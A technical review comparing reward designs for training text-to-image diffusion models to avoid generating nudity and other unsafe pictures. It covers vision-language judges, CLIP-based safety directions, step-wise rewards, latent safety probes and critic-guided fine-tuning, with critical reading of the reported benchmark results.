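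| LLaVA-score | Probability of "yes" | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-Reward | Number from a reward head | 0.35 |
| ImageGuard | Written safety verdict | 0.85 |
| LlavaGuard | Rating, category and rationale | 4.30 |

Judging one picture at a time, LlavaGuard would need about 31 hours and LLaVA-Reward about 2.5 hours for 100 training rounds of 256 pictures, the size Black and colleagues used. Written judges can still be practical for a developer who can afford several graphics cards, although Zhou and colleagues say that long policy prompts make them impractical for this kind of training. Wang and colleagues' pairwise judge made 112 comparisons in 7 seconds on four H800 cards, or about 0.06 seconds each. Pairwise judging takes much longer with larger groups, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Going from 8 to 16 pictures per prompt raised the judging time from 7 to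 22 seconds per training step, while the time for grading pictures individually rose from 3 to 5 seconds.

The 112 comparisons come from four groups of eight pictures, with 28 pairs in each group, so the judge saw each pair only once. This could be a problem if its answer depends on the order of the pictures. Chen and colleagues found that order had large effects in open models. On their safety pairs, Qwen-VL-Chat chose correctly 6.8% of the time when the safer picture came first and 60.1% when it came second. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal such a bias but double the number of comparisons. Newer judges may be less sensitive to order, but a trainer should check before using one.

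The grading scale can matter just as much. InternVL-Chat 1.5 had an accuracy of 27.6% on prompt matching when it graded from 0 to 5, and 75.8% from 0 to 10. GPT-4o stayed between 56% and 64% on every scale. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges generally do better with verbal grades, such as "poor" or "good", than with numbers. Their averages over all the models only weakly support this, since the 0-to-10 scale reached 37.6% and the best verbal scale 35.6%. Changing the scale is easy, so a developer can try several on a few hundred labelled pictures before training starts.

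A judge may also score pictures differently depending on who is in them. Chen and colleagues showed each judge pictures of people who differed in age, race, gender and other characteristics, and asked how likely each person was to have a given occupation. An unbiased judge should give them all similar scores. GPT-4o's scores were close enough in 66% of comparisons, GPT-4V's in 79% and InternVL's in only 25%. A judge with very coarse grades can do well on this test by giving most people the same score. The test also doesn't cover safety, where a biased judge might flag bare shoulders more often on women than on men. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would teach the generator to cover women more than men, even for prompts that have nothing to do with nudity. A developer could test for this bias before using the judge as a reward, with pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's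 gender.

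## Can the reward be built from text descriptions, without a safety classifier?

A vision-language judge can be instructed in words, but it needs billions of parameters to score each picture. CLIP is far smaller and can measure how well a picture matches a text. The main method in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, from May 2026, builds its reward from CLIP embeddings of eight short phrases describing safe and unsafe pictures, so it doesn't require labeling pictures or training a detector.

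### From eight phrases to a reward

The embeddings come from HPSv2, a version of CLIP that other researchers adapted to predict which generated pictures people prefer. Every embedding, of a text or a picture, has length 1. The developers wrote five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". They averaged the embeddings in each list and took the normalised difference as a safety direction:

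$$v=\frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}$$

Let $z_c$ be the embedding of a prompt and $z_x$ that of a picture. If the projection $s(c)=z_c\cdot v$ is negative, the prompt counts as unsafe, and the scorer replaces its embedding with a shifted one:

$$z'_c=\frac{z_c+\alpha v}{\lVert z_c+\alpha v\rVert},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The reward is $z_x\cdot z'_c$ for unsafe prompts and the ordinary similarity $z_x\cdot z_c$ for all others. Only the scorer uses the shifted text. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce an image that fits a safer description when the prompt requests nudity.

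The method assumes that one direction can separate safe from unsafe content for very different prompts. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that such a direction might exist, because earlier work had found that CLIP's embeddings combine concepts in a regular way. The phrases are rough. One of the five safe ones is just "a safe", which may well lie close to pictures of strongboxes. CLIP models also tend to handle negation badly, so "no gore" could lie closer to gore than intended. None of the safe phrases mentions a person, so the direction may lead partly away from people as well as from nudity.

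Here is a two-dimensional example of the shift. The first coordinate measures how strongly a text or picture concerns a person on a beach, and the second measures safety, so $v=(0,1)$. Suppose the prompt "a nude person on a beach" has the embedding $(0.8,-0.6)$. Its projection onto $v$ is −0.6, so the scorer adds $(0,0.5)$ and gets $(0.8,-0.1)$. Dividing by the length, 0.806, gives $(0.99,-0.12)$.

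| Picture | Embedding | Match with original prompt | Match with shifted prompt | Original match × −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person on a beach | (0.80, −0.60) | 1.00 | 0.87 | −1.00 |
| Clothed person on a beach | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| Bowl of fruit | (0, 1) | −0.60 | −0.12 | +0.60 |

The original prompt gives the nude picture the highest reward. The shifted prompt gives the highest reward to the picture of the clothed person, and the bowl of fruit still scores low because it has nothing to do with a beach. The last column shows a cruder reward that only penalises similarity to the unsafe text, and the bowl of fruit scores highest there.

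The clothed person's lead is narrow, and in this example the nude picture scores highest if $\alpha$ falls below about 0.45. Even at 0.5, the shifted text is slightly on the unsafe side, because adding 0.5 to a projection of −0.6 leaves −0.1. A picture of someone wearing very little might lie close to that text and score higher than all three.

Real embeddings may leave more room. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30 for harmless prompts and less than 0.08 for explicit pictures scored against shifted text, although the two ranges come from different prompts. The developers chose $\alpha = 0.5$ by comparing nudity rates at several values, but they don't publish those rates. They show instead that shifted prompts score higher on the safety direction $v$ as $\alpha$ grows. This would happen with any direction, because adding more of $v$ to a vector turns it towards $v$, so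 it is not evidence about the pictures.

### The classifier inside the reward

Multiplying out the reward for an unsafe prompt gives

$$z_x\cdot z'_c=\frac{z_x\cdot z_c+\alpha\,(z_x\cdot v)}{\lVert z_c+\alpha v\rVert}$$

The denominator depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every picture in a GRPO group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The advantages are therefore the same as if the reward were the picture's match with the original, unsafe prompt plus half of $z_x\cdot v$.

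That second term is a safety classifier. Up to a constant factor, it is the picture's average similarity to the safe phrases minus its average similarity to the unsafe ones. Q16 makes much the same comparison with its two learned soft prompts. So the method still uses a classifier, though a rather basic one that needs no training. It could easily share the weaknesses of other detectors based on CLIP, such as their trouble with painted nudity. However, a developer can redefine "unsafe" by rewriting a few phrases, and scoring adds almost no computation beyond the prompt-matching reward that many training runs already compute.

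The sum also shows why it matters that the paper gives two versions of its rule. The equation adds the safety term only for prompts with a negative projection, and the project page for *SafeDiffusion-R1* describes the same rule. The algorithm box has no such test and shifts every prompt. Under that version, a picture for a harmless prompt would also earn more for looking wholesome, which might make the generator cover up swimmers and athletes. But that version would help with prompts that sound harmless and still produce unsafe pictures, as many in I2P do. Under the equation, the projection for such a prompt might not be negative, and the prompt would then get no safety term. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which version the published training code follows.

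### Training and headline results

The developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO, changing only LoRA weights in the attention layers (about 2.4 million parameters, compared with 860 million in the denoiser). Grok, a language model from xAI, wrote about 1,900 prompts asking for nudity. About 7,100 more prompts came from Liu and colleagues' work on Flow-GRPO and describe objects with particular numbers, colours and positions. A full run lasted 300 epochs and took about 72 GPU-hours. Each group had 16 pictures in the main experiments and 4 in the ablations. All pictures in a group start from the same noise and differ only because of the noise the sampler adds during generation.

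The training also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5, but its formula uses the importance ratio, which compares the current weights with those that drew the latest batch. If the code follows the formula, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, as clipping does, but doesn't stop it from drifting over many rounds. The developers cite a divergence below 0.05 throughout training as confirmation that the model didn't drift, but if it was measured this way, it shows only that no single round moved the model far.

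The table below gives the main results. NudeNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.6, counted body parts in images generated from all the I2P prompts, and the FID values are for 3,000 COCO captions. The variant in the last column apparently replaces the safe phrases with a full stop, so the direction leads away from the three sexual phrases without leading towards any specific concept.

| Measure | Original model | Main model | Variant without safe phrases |
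|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections, total | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| of which breasts, genitals and buttocks | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| of which feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 27 | 12 |
| Inappropriate according to Q16 (%) | 48.9 | 18.07 | 33.43 |
| FID | 37.35 | 52.28 | 48.50 |
| GenEval accuracy (%) | 42.08 | 47.83 | not given |

The abstract reports 15 detections, a Q16 rate of 18.07% and a GenEval accuracy of 47.83% as if one model had achieved all three. According to the paper's tables, the 15 detections belong to the variant, whose Q16 rate is almost twice the reported 18.07%. The project page makes this distinction clear. The two models differ less on nudity than their totals of 31 and 15 suggest, because nearly all of the gap comes from detections of feet, bellies and armpits. Their counts for breasts, genitals and buttocks are almost the same.

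For content other than nudity, the main model looks much better than the variant. One plausible reason is that its safe phrases also rule out violence, gore and weapons, while the variant's descriptive phrases are all about sex. In the paper's comparison of total detections, two concept-removal methods, SAeUron (18) and AdvUnlearn (23), did better than the main model and slightly worse than the variant.

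It is also unclear which phrases produced the three figures in the abstract. According to the paper's appendix, the main experiments used the eight phrases, but a mirrored copy of the *SafeDiffusion-R1* model card describes the main model as trained with 25 safe and 20 unsafe phrases and attributes all three figures to it. The paper, however, reports that a run with a larger, more varied set of phrases reduced GenEval accuracy to 10.8%. If that set is the one on the model card, the card and the paper contradict each other.

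If that run used the long list printed in the appendix, the phrases in it may explain the collapse. They include "a delicious food photograph", "a cute animal photo" and "a crisp product photo on a neutral background". Averaging such phrases gives a direction that leads towards food, animals and product shots as well as away from nudity, and those subjects have little to do with whether a generator draws a bench to the left of a dog. The developers don't test this explanation, but the drop from over 40% to 10.8% suggests that the phrases need to be chosen as carefully as a detector.

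### Other rewards made from text

The developers compared their shifted target with other rewards. Here they measured nudity by the mean NudeNet score on prompts for nude images, so a score near 1 means almost every picture contained nudity. The FID values can't be compared with those in the previous table, because even the original model has an FID of about 91 in this test.

| Reward | Harmless prompts | Nudity prompts | Mean unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
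|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Safe-CLIP | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0.700 | 28.41 | 91.84 |
| Safe-CLIP | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| Safe-CLIP | 100,000 | 1,900 | 0.816 | 28.23 | 93.27 |
| CLIP score × −1 | none | 1,500 | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Shifted target | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

Multiplying the CLIP score by −1 nearly eliminated nudity, but the pictures became blurred and lost their colour and structure. The bowl of fruit in the earlier example shows how this can happen. A picture can very easily be unlike a text, and a shapeless picture is unlike almost any text. The gradients also spiked during training, which the paper attributes to the absence of a positive reward. That can't be literally true, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and would compute the same advantages if every reward were 10 points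 higher. The run instead lacked a description for good pictures to match.

It also lacked harmless prompts, so we can't tell from this run alone how much of the damage came from the negative reward. The Safe-CLIP reward also discouraged matches with unsafe text, but it encouraged matches with harmless prompts too. The Safe-CLIP run with 7,000 harmless prompts had about the same FID as the shifted target. Harmless prompts therefore probably protect image quality under either reward, and the shifted target's advantage is that it removes much more nudity.

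Why did Safe-CLIP remove less? Poppi and colleagues built it to make CLIP ignore unsafe content. They assembled 165,000 sets of four items, each with a harmless caption and picture from COCO, an unsafe rewriting of the caption by a language model, and an unsafe picture to go with it. They then trained both of CLIP's encoders, $T$ for text and $V$ for pictures, so that an unsafe item lands where the original encoders $T_0$ and $V_0$ put its safe counterpart:

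$$T(t_{\text{unsafe}})\approx T_0(t_{\text{safe}}),\qquad V(x_{\text{unsafe}})\approx V_0(x_{\text{safe}})$$

This has an advantage over one fixed direction because the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. Poppi and colleagues wanted a safer component for searching, captioning and generating pictures. Ignoring nudity is useful for those tasks, but it is a poor property in a judge. If the picture encoder worked perfectly, a nude picture and its clothed counterpart would have nearly the same embedding and get nearly the same reward, so training would not favor either one.

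The encoder evidently doesn't work perfectly, since the run with 7,000 harmless prompts cut the unsafe score to 0.246. The number of prompts alone can't easily explain the scores of 0.700 and 0.816 in the other two runs. With 100,000 harmless prompts, fewer than 2% of the prompts ask for nudity, so a weak effect is expected. But with 2,000, almost half of them do, so nudity should have fallen the most. The paper doesn't explain this, and with one run per setting, the cause could be chance or a difference in the harmless prompts.

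The comparison also changes more than the shift, because only the run with the shifted target uses HPSv2's embeddings. A separate test comes closer to isolating the shift. The developers generated pictures with nine sampling procedures at several stages of training. The mean unsafe score stayed above 0.6 throughout for the model trained without the shift, but fell almost to zero under all nine procedures for the model trained with it. The developers say little about how they trained the unshifted model, but if it used HPSv2 with $\alpha=0$, the result is good evidence that the shift itself removes the nudity.

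A trainer can also have a language model rewrite each unsafe prompt and reward the picture for matching the new text. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) used this idea in GRPO training of FLUX.1 Schnell, a flow-matching model. GPT-4 wrote prompts containing nudity and a closely matching version of each without it. The nudity reward added a detector's verdict to the CLIP match, so it doesn't test whether text is enough. For objects and artistic styles, however, the reward for removing them was only

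$$r=\mathrm{CLIP}(x,c_{\text{clean}})$$

where $c_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt without the unwanted concept. Used alone, this failed to remove gas pumps. An image classifier still recognised them 88.8% as often as before training. One likely reason is that a text which merely omits gas pumps gives the generator little reason to avoid them. A picture of a road with a gas pump still matches "a road" quite well. The safety direction in *SafeDiffusion-R1* subtracts the unsafe phrases explicitly, so it penalises the unwanted content directly.

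The rate fell to zero when the trainers alternated this reward with a second one for unrelated prompts, which encouraged good matches between prompt and picture and penalised changes from reference pictures. *FlowErase-RL* doesn't explain why a reward for unrelated prompts helps to remove gas pumps, and the reason isn't obvious. With both rewards, the approach worked on all ten objects tested. On average, the classifier recognised the removed objects 0.8% as often as before, and the other objects 98% as often. The classifier had no part in the reward, so this is fairly strong evidence that text-based rewards can remove a concrete object. Nudity is harder to leave out of a text description, because many prompts imply it without naming it.

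### The gain on GenEval and the loss on FID

GenEval accuracy rose by almost six points, but about 7,100 of the roughly 9,000 training prompts resemble GenEval's own test prompts, and on those the model was rewarded simply for matching the text. This practice for the test weakens the developers' case that safety training improved the model's ability to compose a scene. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from drawing two named objects together, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 61.4%. Counting accuracy fell slightly, from 31.6% to 30.0%.

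A more informative run, trained on nudity prompts alone, reached 44.12% accuracy, two points above the original model. If we treat the 2,212 test pictures as independent, the standard error of that difference is about one point, so the improvement may be partly luck. But removing nudity didn't noticeably harm composition. By contrast, RECE, which edits the model's weights directly, reduced accuracy to 38.36%.

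The CLIP score hardly changed either, going from 0.313 to 0.311, but that is weak evidence that nothing was lost. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five other safety methods on a broader benchmark of composition. The CLIP score was 0.31 for the original model and 0.30 or 0.31 with every method. Yet one of them, STEREO, lowered the score for correct colours from 0.37 to 0.29 and for correct numbers from 0.45 to 0.38. A model can evidently get many details wrong without much effect on its CLIP score, so the GenEval results are stronger evidence here.

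FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Several older methods did much better, including Erased Stable Diffusion with 40.73. The developers attribute the increase mainly to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs, and they think FID reflects that shift more than visual quality. They also argue that some rival methods get a low FID by producing less varied pictures, but this argument is weak because a loss of variety normally makes FID worse.

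Results from *FlowErase-RL* also give a reason to doubt the first explanation. It too trained on the model's own pictures, but on FLUX.1 Schnell the FID improved slightly, from 21.98 to 21.27, while NudeNet detections fell from 602 to 53. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method reduced detections from 743 to 29 but raised FID from 34.86 to 56.38, a larger increase than in *SafeDiffusion-R1*. So training on generated pictures isn't enough by itself to raise FID, and the choice of base model seems to matter a great deal. *FlowErase-RL* hypothesizes that a smaller model is easier to damage, but nobody has tested this. Its second reward also used some COCO prompts, which may have kept FID low on FLUX but didn't prevent the increase on Stable Diffusion.

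The increase in FID may have other causes. HPSv2 may favour a polished look that few COCO photographs have, and most of the training prompts ask for plain arrangements of objects. A KL penalty that limits change only within each round would let either tendency build up over 300 epochs. The variant without safe phrases had an FID of 48.50, so most of the increase probably comes from something the two models share. Training on the 7,100 compositional prompts alone, without any shift, would help test this. If FID rose just as much in that run, the safety term would not be the cause. The run's GenEval accuracy would also show how much of the six-point gain came from training on such prompts.

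## Can the penalty be given before the image is finished?

Almost every reward described so far scores the finished picture and gives all its denoising steps the same credit or blame. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out that this overestimates the influence of some steps and underestimates that of others. Training still works, because harmless steps turn up in both safe and unsafe paths and the errors cancel out over many pictures. But generating those pictures takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, so an earlier score could save much of it.

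### Which step is to blame?

Early denoising steps set a picture's layout, and late ones set its texture. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* explains that coarse shapes emerge first because they are much stronger than fine details in natural pictures, while the noise is equally strong at every scale. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that if the prompt changes partway through, the finished picture largely keeps the features that the early steps gave it. Early steps probably also determine whether a picture contains a large unclothed body.

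A score given only to the finished image can reward a harmful early step. If an early step leads towards a nude figure and later steps cover it up, the finished image is safe, so training reinforces the early step along with the others.

If we could give each unfinished picture a score $r_t$, we could reward each step for the change it makes. With steps numbered backwards, so that $r_0$ belongs to the finished picture, the gain is

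$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t=r_0-r_T$$

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so for a given starting noise, maximising the total gain is the same as maximising the final reward, but each step now has its own share of the total.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* trains with these gains, and its method learns faster than Flow-GRPO. On 256 prompts, with a model of human preferences as the reward, the early steps brought the largest gains. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gains. When the sampler added noise uniformly, nearly all pictures lost reward in the late steps, so Deng, Yan and colleagues adjusted the noise at each step. Neither paper used a safety reward.

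### Scoring an unfinished picture

An ordinary detector is little help with a half-denoised picture. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, found that standard classifiers do barely better than guessing on such pictures. The usual solution is to estimate what the finished picture will look like. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, the latent $z_t$, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. The noisy latent is a known mixture of the clean latent and noise, and the denoiser predicts the noise, so we can solve for the clean latent:

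$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from nearly 0 at the start of denoising to nearly 1 at the end. The model already makes the prediction at every step, so this estimate takes almost no extra compute.

The accuracy of the one-step estimate depends heavily on the step. An error in the predicted noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$ and 0.33 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the estimate as often inaccurate at early steps. Even a perfect denoiser would not help much there, because it predicts the average of all the pictures that could still emerge. If half of them are nude and half clothed, the detector receives a blur of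 the two. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* gets better estimates by replacing the single jump with five quick denoising steps, which takes more computation.

Han and Lee compared the CLIP embeddings of estimated and finished pictures. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 with 15 of the 50 steps left, and above 0.95 with 10 left. This suggests that the estimates capture the scene as a whole, but a clothed and a nude version of the same scene may also have similar embeddings.

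Running the full detectors on every estimate would be slow. Han and Lee's safety score combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service, so each score requires decoding a picture and sending a request to OpenAI. Their training uses 20,000 pictures with nine checkpoints each, or 180,000 scores. They therefore trained a latent safety probe on 5,000 runs of the unmodified generator. The probe is a network with about 0.4 million parameters that predicts the combined score from the estimated clean latent and the step number.

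Other methods also reduce the computation needed. *FlowGuard* replaces the decoder with a linear map, which cuts decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reuses parts of the diffusion model itself to predict human preferences from noisy latents. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at a single step, and reports an average accuracy of 92%. That figure may overstate how well the method detects unsafe content, because the unsafe training examples all came from I2P prompts and the safe ones from COCO captions, so the classifier could succeed partly by telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

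Han and Lee's probe is trained on scores given to individual pictures, which is a better target, although its prompts are split evenly between the same two sources. Its AUROC is 0.96, meaning it gives a random unsafe example a higher score than a random safe one 96% of the time. It misses 4% of the unsafe examples. Han and Lee don't break these figures down by step, so the probe could be much worse at early steps.

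The probe also learns its teachers' errors. With the published weights (0.4 for NudeNet and 0.6 for the moderation service), even a picture with NudeNet's highest possible nudity score counts as safe unless the moderation service gives it at least 0.17. Han and Lee call the service's endpoint "text-moderation-latest", which sounds like a model for text, and they don't explain how it scored pictures.

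### A controller for a frozen generator

Han and Lee leave the generator's weights unchanged and train a small controller that intervenes during denoising. At each checkpoint, the controller receives the probe's score, the step number and summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise. It also retains information from earlier checkpoints. It outputs a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the intervention.

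What it suppresses depends on three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with a text describing unsafe content. Subtracting the first from each of the others gives a prompt direction $\Delta^c$ and an unsafe direction $\Delta^u$. Wherever the two agree in sign and the unsafe one isn't negligible, the method takes the smaller of the two magnitudes. It sets the rest to zero. The result $d_t$ covers only changes that the user's prompt and the unsafe text both call for, and the sampler then uses

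$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t^{\text{base}}-3\,a_t\,d_t$$

Suppose the prompt direction is 0.3 and the unsafe direction 0.2 at some position in the latent. Then $d_t$ is 0.2, and an intervention of strength 0.5 subtracts 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The prompt adds 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.25, because the sampler multiplies its direction by 7.5. Since $d_t$ is never larger than the prompt direction, even a full-strength intervention cancels at most 3/7.5, or 40%, of the prompt's effect. The controller acts at nine of the 50 steps, so it has to redirect the generation without overriding the prompt.

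Han and Lee train it with PPO. The reward at each checkpoint is

$$r_t=\lambda_s(t)\,(\hat s_{t+m}-\hat s_t)-\lambda_i\,\eta\,a_t^2-\lambda_d\,\lVert z_t-z_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

where $\hat s$ is the probe's unsafe score and $m=5$ is the number of steps between checkpoints. The first term pays for a fall in the score since the previous checkpoint, the next charges for intervening, and the last charges for moving the latent away from where it would have gone. The finished picture earns a further reward, a weighted sum of an aesthetic score, a CLIP score and a penalty for any remaining unsafe content.

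The penalty for intervening is tiny. With the published settings ($\lambda_i=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$), intervening at full strength adds a penalty of 0.001 per checkpoint, which a drop of 0.01 in the unsafe score would offset even at the earliest checkpoint. The distance penalty matters far more. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent normally has 16,384 values, and changing each by only 0.01 would add a penalty of about 0.08.

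### Early gains and late rewards

The weight $\lambda_s(t)$ rises from 0.1 at the start of denoising to 1.0 at the end. Han and Lee chose this because the estimated picture is more reliable late in the process, but it also gives the controller an incentive to wait. If the unsafe score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at the start, the controller receives a reward of about 0.06. If the same fall happens at the end, it receives 0.6, even though the finished pictures may be equally safe. A constant weight would remove this incentive, because the rewards would add up to the same total whenever the fall happened.

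Han and Lee's test of attacks during generation suggests that waiting is risky if early steps settle most of the picture. They started with a harmless prompt, switched to a matching prompt for nudity partway through, and added a small disturbance to the latent. When the switch came with 35 steps left, 28% of the pictures were inappropriate. With 15 steps left, 48% were, compared with 65% for the uncontrolled generator. They attribute the higher rate at 15 steps to the shorter time left for a correction to take effect.

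Early scoring leaves time for a correction to change the layout, but the probe can recognize the image's content only later. Han and Lee don't report when their trained controller intervenes most, or what happens with a constant weight. Either result would help settle whether the rising weight is a good choice.

### How much safer were the pictures?

The test used 647 I2P prompts from outside the training set, plus adversarial versions made with four attack methods. The table shows the share of pictures with a combined score above 0.5. SAFREE is another method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

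| Method | SD 1.5, I2P | SD 1.5, adversarial | SD 2.0, I2P | SD 2.0, adversarial | SD 3.0, I2P | SD 3.0, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| SAFREE | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Controller | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

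The controller cuts the share of unsafe pictures by roughly half or more, but about one in five of the I2P prompts still produces one. Q16, which was not used in the reward, gives similar results. The controller's lead over SAFREE is small, and with one picture per prompt, each figure for the I2P prompts has a standard error of about 0.016. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller's FID was 15.76, better than SAFREE's 17.12 but worse than the original generator's 14.43.

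On Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing the step-wise reward and training the controller only on the finished picture raised the share of inappropriate pictures from 0.19 to 0.31 on the I2P prompts and from 0.17 to 0.29 on the adversarial ones. FID hardly changed.

The 0.19 doesn't match the main table, which gives 0.21 for what appears to be the same model and prompts. A separate test gives 0.21 with checkpoints every five steps and 0.19 with every three, so the ablation may have used the shorter interval. But the paper's results by content category also average 0.19, and they show the controller beating SAFREE in all seven categories, which is incompatible with their tie at 0.21 in the main table. Whichever figure is right, the step-wise reward seems to remove about a third of the inappropriate pictures that remain without it.

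That doesn't prove that the timing was responsible, because the experiment also changed the amount of safety reward. With the step-wise terms, a fall in the unsafe score is rewarded at the checkpoints and again in the final sum. Removing those terms leaves only the final penalty, which the aesthetic and CLIP scores can outweigh. A fairer comparison would increase the weight of the final penalty to make up for the terms removed.

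In the test of different intervals, cutting the number of checkpoints from 49 to nine increased the share of inappropriate pictures only from 0.17 to 0.21, but cutting one more increased it to 0.34. Han and Lee explain that unsafe content has more time to spread between checkpoints, but one extra step between them seems a weak reason for such a jump. If chance in training caused it, chance could also account for much of the 0.12 difference in the ablation. Repeating both experiments with several random seeds would show how much the results vary.

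### A critic for a generator in training

Vysotskyi and colleagues address the same problem while fine-tuning the generator itself, with LoRA. Their paper speaks of dense, step-by-step signals, but the reward still comes only from the finished picture. What they add is a critic, a network $V(x_t,c,t)$ that looks at a noisy latent and predicts the final reward. The advantage of each step is

$$A_t=r(x_0,c)-V(x_t,c,t)$$

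Take an invented four-step run in which the second step introduces nudity. The final reward is 0, and the prompt's average reward is 0.6.

| Step | Expected reward before the step | Expected reward after it | Final reward minus prompt average | Final reward minus critic's prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
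| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Using the critic removes most of the penalty from the later steps, because the picture was already likely to be unsafe when they began, but step 1 is still penalized as much as step 2. Only the gain singles out the step that made the picture likely to be unsafe. But the gain is right only if the predictions are right, whereas a poor critic leaves the gradient noisy but unbiased, because it is used only as a baseline. This is a good reason to prefer the critic when predictions from noisy latents are unreliable, as they are here.

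The critic decodes the noisy latent into a picture and passes it to a CLIP image encoder, with extra layers that adjust for the step number. Vysotskyi and colleagues tested the design with a version that had to predict which of 20 kinds of object a noisy picture would show. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 30% without the step number and 5% for guessing. Although the formula includes the prompt $c$, the network they describe doesn't seem to receive it. That would make the critic less accurate at the first steps, when the latent is almost pure noise and the prompt is the best clue to how the picture will turn out.

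They compared their method with DDPO using an aesthetic score as the reward. With the critic, training progressed faster, reached a higher final score and had less noisy gradients. They did not repeat this comparison with a safety reward, so the safety results below show the effect of the whole method, not of the critic alone.

### Which concepts did it remove?

The main experiments removed 20 kinds of object, such as bears, fish, towers and waterfalls, with a separate model fine-tuned for each. The reward was 10 times a CLIP-based classifier's estimate of the probability that the object was absent. The table shows how often a different classifier failed to recognise the removed object, how often it still recognised the other objects, and the FID. The figures for rival methods come from an earlier paper.

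| Method | Target removed (%) | Other objects kept (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-guided training | 95.4 | 81.6 | 68.4 |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 182.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 92.2 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 61.1 |
| EraseDiff | 86.7 | 94.0 | 81.4 |
| SAeUron | 78.8 | 95.5 | 62.2 |

Critic-guided training removed the targets most reliably and did much less damage than the two methods that came closest to it in removal. SalUn and EraseDiff have better averages across the first two columns. The damage varied widely between objects. The classifier recognised 96% of the other objects after rabbits were removed, but only 65% after fish were removed. Training used no prompts for other objects and no reward for keeping them, which probably explains much of the loss.

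In the nudity experiment, NudeNet served only for testing. In images generated from the I2P prompts, it detected 40 exposed body parts after critic-guided training, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 123 for Erased Stable Diffusion and 18 for SAeUron. (The fine-tuned model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, so 743 is not exactly its baseline.) Concept Pinpoint Eraser also had 40 detections, but only 14 of them were breasts, genitals or buttocks, compared with 26 after critic-guided training. The CLIP score after critic-guided training was 30.27, compared with 31.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

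Vysotskyi and colleagues also ran an automated attack that rewrites prompts until the model generates nudity. The attack succeeded for 9.7% of the prompts with their method, compared with 76% for Erased Stable Diffusion, 11% for SalUn and 2% for EraseDiff.

### Steering each picture or changing the generator

| | Controller | Critic-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | A separate network with about 0.8 million parameters | LoRA weights in the denoiser |
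| What the reward is based on | Estimated clean latents at nine checkpoints, and the finished picture | The finished picture only |
| Role of the early prediction | Part of the reward, and an input to the controller | A baseline for the final reward |
| Reported training | 20,000 pictures, one A6000 card | 2–5 hours per concept, one H100 card |
| Extra work for each new picture | Probe, controller and an extra noise prediction at each checkpoint | None |

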